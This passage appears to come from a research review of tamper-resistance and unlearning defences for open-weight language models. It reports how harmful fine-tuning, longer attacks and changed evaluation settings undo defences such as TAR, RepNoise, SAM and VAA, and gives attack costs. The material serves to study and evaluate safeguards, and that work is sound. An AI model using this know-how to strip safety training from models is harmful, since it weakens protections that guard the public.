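| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2% | 28.5% | 29.7% | 31.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology, so NPO with SAM ended up close to where it started. SAM helped much more in some other combinations. (The cybersecurity result for MLP Breaking with SAM needs checking, because every figure in that row also appears in the row for another dataset.)

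Xiao and colleagues explain the recovery by how much the model's representations vary in each direction. If the variance along a direction is σ², they estimate that T relearning steps reverse a fraction

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change that unlearning made there, where c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. They therefore steer unlearning towards low-variance directions. This improved MLP Breaking with CIR from 37.2% to 31.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.7% to 26.4% on biology. SAM did better still on cybersecurity, at 28.5%, which fits poorly with their description of its benefits as limited.

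### Different attacks, and the reply from TAR's developers

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes representations of harmful text towards random noise. Small changes to the evaluation defeated both. For RepNoise, shuffling the training data and repeating the original attack with different random seeds was enough. Different training software, slightly different settings and a new prompt format also altered the results. The team also warns that a low WMDP score doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone.

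In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the later version, which cites that critique, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". They also acknowledge that TAR's resistance varies when attackers train only a small set of added parameters or use learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They reply that developers can patch such weaknesses by adding the successful attacks to training, and that the results still show progress is possible. Patching helps against known attacks, but an attacker can choose a new one after the weights are released.

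*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. The defences included Vaccine, Booster and a version of Fan's SAM method adapted to preserve refusals instead of removing knowledge. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.37 on average but by as little as 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.

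On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no lasting difference. All six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.07. VAA combines weight perturbations with extra attention to the safety examples the model handles worst. However, the VAA model's general ability at release was already much lower than the undefended model's, at 0.43 against 0.66. Each run used a single random seed, and an even longer attack might defeat VAA too.

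Longer attacks can be cheap. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that one 10,000-step test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), run on a small model, cost about $200. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of breaking these defences changes with model size. *Deep Ignorance* takes a different approach and filters unwanted material out of the model's initial training data, so an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of restoring it.
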